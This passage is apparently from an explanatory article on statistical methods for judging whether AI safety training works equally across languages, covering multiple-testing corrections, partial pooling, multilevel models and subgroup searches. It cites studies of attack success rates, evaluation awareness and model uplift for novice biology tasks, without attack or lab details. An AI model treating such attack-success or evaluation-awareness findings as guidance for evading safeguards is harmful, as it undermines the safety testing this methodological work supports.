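This one test replaces ten, so it needs no correction for multiple languages. But it also has low power, so a p-value of .12 doesn't show that the training works equally well in every language. Sechidis and colleagues recommend treating the result as a graded measure of how much to trust the analyses that follow, rather than continuing only if the p-value is below .05.

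A simulation illustrates the risk of false findings. It used data on 500 patients with 30 features, two of which truly changed the treatment's effect. The overall test gave p = .084. The analysis ranked one of those two features first and the other fourth. The pair of features that seemed to interact most strongly included one that had no influence on the treatment's effect.

### Correcting for the number of tests

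Suppose a team declares ten interaction tests in advance and gets these p-values: .001, .004, .012, .018, .024, .041, .060, .20, .45 and .80. Six are below .05 before correction.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false finding across all the tests at 5% or less by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value has to be at or below .005, and two of the ten meet that threshold.

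Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly easier thresholds. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/10, the next with .05/9, then .05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among declared findings. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $k$ × .05/10, finds the largest p-value that passes, and accepts it and every smaller one.

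| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .001 | .0050 | .005 |
| 2 | .004 | .0056 | .010 |
| 3 | .012 | .0063 | .015 |
| 4 | .018 | .0071 | .020 |
| 5 | .024 | .0083 | .025 |
| 6 | .041 | .0100 | .030 |
| 7 | .060 | .0125 | .035 |

Holm stops at the third p-value, so it also gives two findings, while Benjamini–Hochberg gives five. The remaining three p-values are far above every threshold in both methods.

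The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on how the findings will be used. A developer who will retest every flagged language can tolerate a few false alarms and should probably use Benjamini–Hochberg. A company about to withhold a safeguard from speakers of one language should use Holm, because a single false finding would do harm. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Comparisons that share an English baseline usually are positively related, but a mixture of contrasts in opposite directions may not be.

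The size of the family matters as much as the correction method. With all 420 cells in one family, the Bonferroni threshold is about .0001. An interaction with a standard error of 3.4 points would have to reach 13 points to pass, which is hardly possible when rates are near 10%. Researchers are then tempted to define small families around whatever looked promising in the results, which brings back the false findings.

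Recent studies differ in how they group tests into families, the sets of tests that are corrected together. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* applies the Holm correction separately to 12 odds ratios and to three joint tests, for harmful prompts and again for harmless ones. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which compares the safety of tool-using models across languages, bases its language claims on one paired difference per model and adjusts for four comparisons under each system prompt. It also fits a large regression, but labels those results supplementary and doesn't count them as further discoveries. This is a good way to report an extra analysis without enlarging the family or implying that the analysis was planned.

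### Partial pooling

Correction for multiple tests determines which findings to declare, but it doesn't improve the estimates. In the ten-language example, the estimate for the language at +4 stays the same after any correction, and readers will remember it as the language where training backfired.

Partial pooling treats the ten effects as related. It first works out how much the true effects seem to vary. The ten estimates have a variance of about 25, of which 16 is measurement error (the standard error of 4, squared). That leaves 9, so the true effects have a standard deviation $s$ of about 3. Each estimate then moves towards the average $m$:

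$$\hat E_g = m + w\,(E_g-m),\qquad w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+SE^2}=\frac{9}{9+16}=0.36$$

Each language keeps 36% of its distance from the average.

| Estimated effect | Distance from the average of −5 | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | −7 | −7.5 |
| −2 | +3 | −3.9 |
| +4 | +9 | −1.8 |

The pooled estimate no longer shows a reversal and suggests that training helps a little in that language. Its standard error is about 2.4 points, so there is roughly a 23% chance that the true effect is harmful, and the uncertainty is slightly greater after allowing for errors in $m$ and $s$. Someone responsible for that language should collect more data before relying on either estimate.

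Partial pooling preserves reversals that are measured precisely. If the standard error were 1 point instead of 4 and the true spread were the same, each language's estimate would keep 90% of its distance from the average, and the estimate of +4 would become +3.1.

Pooling can also reveal a difference. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. The two models being compared differ, but noise from that task makes the ordinary confidence interval for their difference include zero. A statistical model that shares information across tasks reduces this noise.

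Pulling each language's estimate towards a shared average assumes that the researcher had no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one language to differ from another in a particular direction. If there is such a reason, pulling Swahili towards an average dominated by European languages would hide a real gap. The researcher can instead pull each low-resource language towards a separate average for low-resource languages.

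### A model for prompts and languages

In practice, researchers estimate all of this at once with a multilevel logistic model. For prompt $i$ in language $L$, with $T$ = 1 after the intervention and 0 before it,

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{unsafe})=\alpha+a_i+b_L+T\,(\beta+\gamma R_L+c_i+d_L)$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which lets the terms add up without producing rates below 0% or above 100%. The terms are:

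- $\alpha$, the starting level in a typical high-resource language;
- $a_i$ and $b_L$, how much this prompt and this language raise or lower the starting level;
- $\beta$, the average effect of the intervention in high-resource languages;
- $\gamma$, the declared interaction, where $R_L$ is 1 for low-resource languages and 0 for others;
- $c_i$ and $d_L$, how much more or less the intervention does for this prompt and this language than the other terms predict.

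The model assumes that each set of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ values follows its own bell curve centered on zero, and it estimates the width of each curve. The width for $d_L$ measures how much the effect varies between languages beyond what the declared moderator explains. The model also partially pools the individual $d_L$ estimates.

With $\alpha$ = −2.2 and $\beta$ = −1, the intervention lowers attack success for a typical prompt from 10% to 3.9% in a high-resource language. With $\gamma$ = 0.6, it lowers the rate only to 6.9% in a low-resource language that also starts at 10%. Readers need these percentages as well as $\gamma$.

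Many published statistical models leave out $c_i$ and $d_L$. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) studies how models judge moral dilemmas when the story, the model's reasoning or both are in Chinese. Its regression gives each model its own starting level but assumes that the languages affect all models equally. The interaction between story language and reasoning language wasn't significant in either dataset (p = .49 and .55). But as the paper points out, this regression measures only shifts in a consistent direction, so strong but opposite reactions from different models can cancel out. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* had the same problem with language effects, so it reported them separately for each model.

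Models with no harmful outcomes cause a different problem. An ordinary regression with a separate term for each model can't fit a rate of exactly zero, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. *Lumen-bench* had three such models, so its analysis dropped them, leaving 174,928 observations from 27 models. A multilevel model could have kept them by pulling their rates slightly towards those of the other models. Dropping the safest models is risky if the question is whether models stay safe across languages.

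A statistical model needs further terms when some of the data points are related. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users with delusions, adds a term for each conversation and each simulated user, because turns in the same conversation resemble one another. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), which studies how language models carry grammar from one language to another, adds one for each of 72 training runs. Safety researchers usually train far fewer models, and such a term can't be estimated from a single run.

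### Searching for groups that nobody named

Researchers sometimes don't know which moderators to declare. Refusal training might fail on long prompts, on polite ones, on prompts that mix two scripts, or only on long, polite prompts about fraud.

Checking possible moderators one at a time is common but inefficient. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) re-examines a survey experiment in which 1,407 American adults chose between invented immigrant profiles. The original researchers ran 13 separate subgroup analyses, by characteristics such as education, party and age. With one independent test per analysis, the chance of at least one false finding would be 49%. Each analysis also needed a cut-off, such as an income of $50,000, and none could show how two characteristics work together.

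A causal tree automates the search for moderators. It tries splitting the prompts on every feature and keeps the split where the effect of safety training differs most between the two groups, for instance prompts above and below 200 words. It then splits each group in the same way until the groups get too small. A causal forest combines many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data, which gives a smoother and more stable prediction of the effect for each kind of prompt.

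A tree will find groups that seem to respond differently even when the effect is the same for everyone, so the effect in each group should be estimated on data that weren't used to choose the groups. This is called honest sample splitting. Suppose that 1,008 prompts are divided equally among 14 harm types, training works equally well on all of them, and the estimate for each type has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the type with the worst result will look about 8.5 points worse than the mean by chance. In a fresh sample of the same size, that type's expected difference from the mean is zero.

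Honest splitting leaves only half the data for each step, so it suits a search with thousands of independent prompts and many features that vary from prompt to prompt. It doesn't suit a search over features of languages, because ten languages give only ten values for script or amount of training text, however many prompts the researcher translates. A forest that treats those prompts as independent will give confidence intervals that are far too narrow. All translations of a request must go into the same half, or the quirks of that request will appear in both.

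A researcher can send each prompt to the checkpoints with and without the intervention, so a full causal forest is often unnecessary. Medical researchers need one partly because they never see the same patient with and without the drug. With prompts, the researcher can observe the change in the result directly and use an ordinary prediction method to look for patterns in it. The researcher still needs to check those patterns on a separate half of the data.

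A search based on attack success alone may also miss groups for which over-refusal rises. *Identifying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Multiple Outcomes using Joint Confidence Intervals* (Argaw, Healey and Kohane, 2022) searches on two outcomes at once, a benefit and a side effect. On simulated patients, choosing groups by the benefit alone revealed little about the side effect, while the joint search separated groups on both outcomes. The paper tests the method only on simulated outcomes, but the idea fits safety training well, because a group matters most if training helps it little and makes the model refuse its harmless requests.

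### Confirming what survives

A finding from any of these searches is a prediction to test on new data. If Benjamini–Hochberg flags five interactions, the team can test only those five on new prompts. Holm then corrects for five tests, so its first threshold is .01 instead of .0001.

The new sample has to be large enough to detect the true difference, which is probably smaller than the one that attracted attention. In the ten-language example, the language at +4 is 9 points from the average before pooling and 3.2 points after. A team that planned for a 9-point difference would collect about an eighth of the prompts it needs to detect a 3.2-point one. Sechidis and colleagues recommend that companies use pooled estimates to decide how large a follow-up trial for a promising subgroup should be.

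The new data needed to confirm a finding depend on the claim. New Swahili prompts can confirm that training has less effect in Swahili, but a claim about low-resource languages in general must be tested in languages that played no part in the first analysis. A claim about a training method must also be tested on new models. Fukui's Japanese result, for example, did not recur in two other models.

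### Judging a reported interaction

Readers often learn of an interaction only after publication, when they can't change how the researchers looked for it. Schandelmaier and colleagues developed a checklist called ICEMAN for judging interactions reported in medical trials, and Sechidis and colleagues list its five main criteria. The table applies these criteria to a result from Neuwinger and colleagues, who measured a rise in attack success in Amharic from 5.8% to 23.1% after training Olmo-3-7B.

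| Criterion | Olmo in Amharic |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | Unlikely, since the training data included Amharic and should have lowered the rate |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | No; the same training made Llama and Apertus safer in Amharic |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Yes; the rise alone is about five standard errors |
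| Did they test few moderators, or allow for the number? | They compared 59 languages, but the result survives a correction for all of them |
| If the moderator is a continuous quantity, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Language is a category, so this doesn't apply |

The figure of five standard errors is cautious because it assumes that the Amharic prompts carry no more information than the 200 original requests behind them. This gives a standard error of at most 3.4 points for a rise of 17.3. Multiplying the resulting p-value by 59 to account for the 59 comparisons still leaves it far below .001, so testing that many comparisons can't explain the rise. Chance variation between training runs might, so a second run would be a more useful check than extra prompts.

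The last criterion matters for claims about low-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues classify Polish as low-resource, while other studies reserve the term for languages like Swahili. A researcher who tries several cutoffs and reports the one with the clearest difference has run several tests. Using the amount of training text as a continuous measure removes the need to choose a cutoff.

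### What a null result does not show

Researchers can also go wrong by reading a non-significant interaction as proof that an effect is the same for everyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) offers a good example. It reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. Of these, 77 were assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models help novices, not how well a safeguard works. Knowing who gets the most help still matters for deciding whom safeguards need to stop.

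Only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence of tasks. That was too few to divide into subgroups, so Hong and colleagues looked for moderators only in the cell culture task, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = .059). They had specified three moderators before learning who was in which group, and added a fourth, YouTube searches, later.

| Moderator | p-value for the interaction |
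|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | .90 |
| Prior biology experience | .27 |
| Prior experience with language models | .12 |
| YouTube searches (not specified in advance) | .38 |

None is significant, and the researchers conclude that they found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. But the trial could reliably have detected only very large differences. If it had compared two equal halves of the participants, the interaction would have had a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the true difference would have had to be about 44 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Models could have raised success by 35 points in one half and lowered it by 9 in the other, and the trial would still have missed this about one time in five. Using the full range of scores instead of two halves would help somewhat, but not enough to rule out differences that matter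 for policy.

The participants were also too alike to test some moderators well. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less, and anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice was ineligible. The result for prior experience therefore compares novices with slightly more experienced ones, and is not evidence about whether models help trained biologists more. The models also date from mid-2025.

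The same trial shows why separate significance tests mislead. The odds ratios for nonverbal reasoning as a predictor of success were almost the same among people without models (1.95) and people with them (1.84), and the interaction test gave p = .90. But only the first was significant (p = .020 versus p = .075), which could be misread as evidence that models make reasoning ability matter less.

A confidence interval for each interaction would have made the limits clear. With a standard error of 16 points, the interval extends about 31 points on either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would therefore be consistent with a benefit twice the average in one half of the participants and no benefit in the other.
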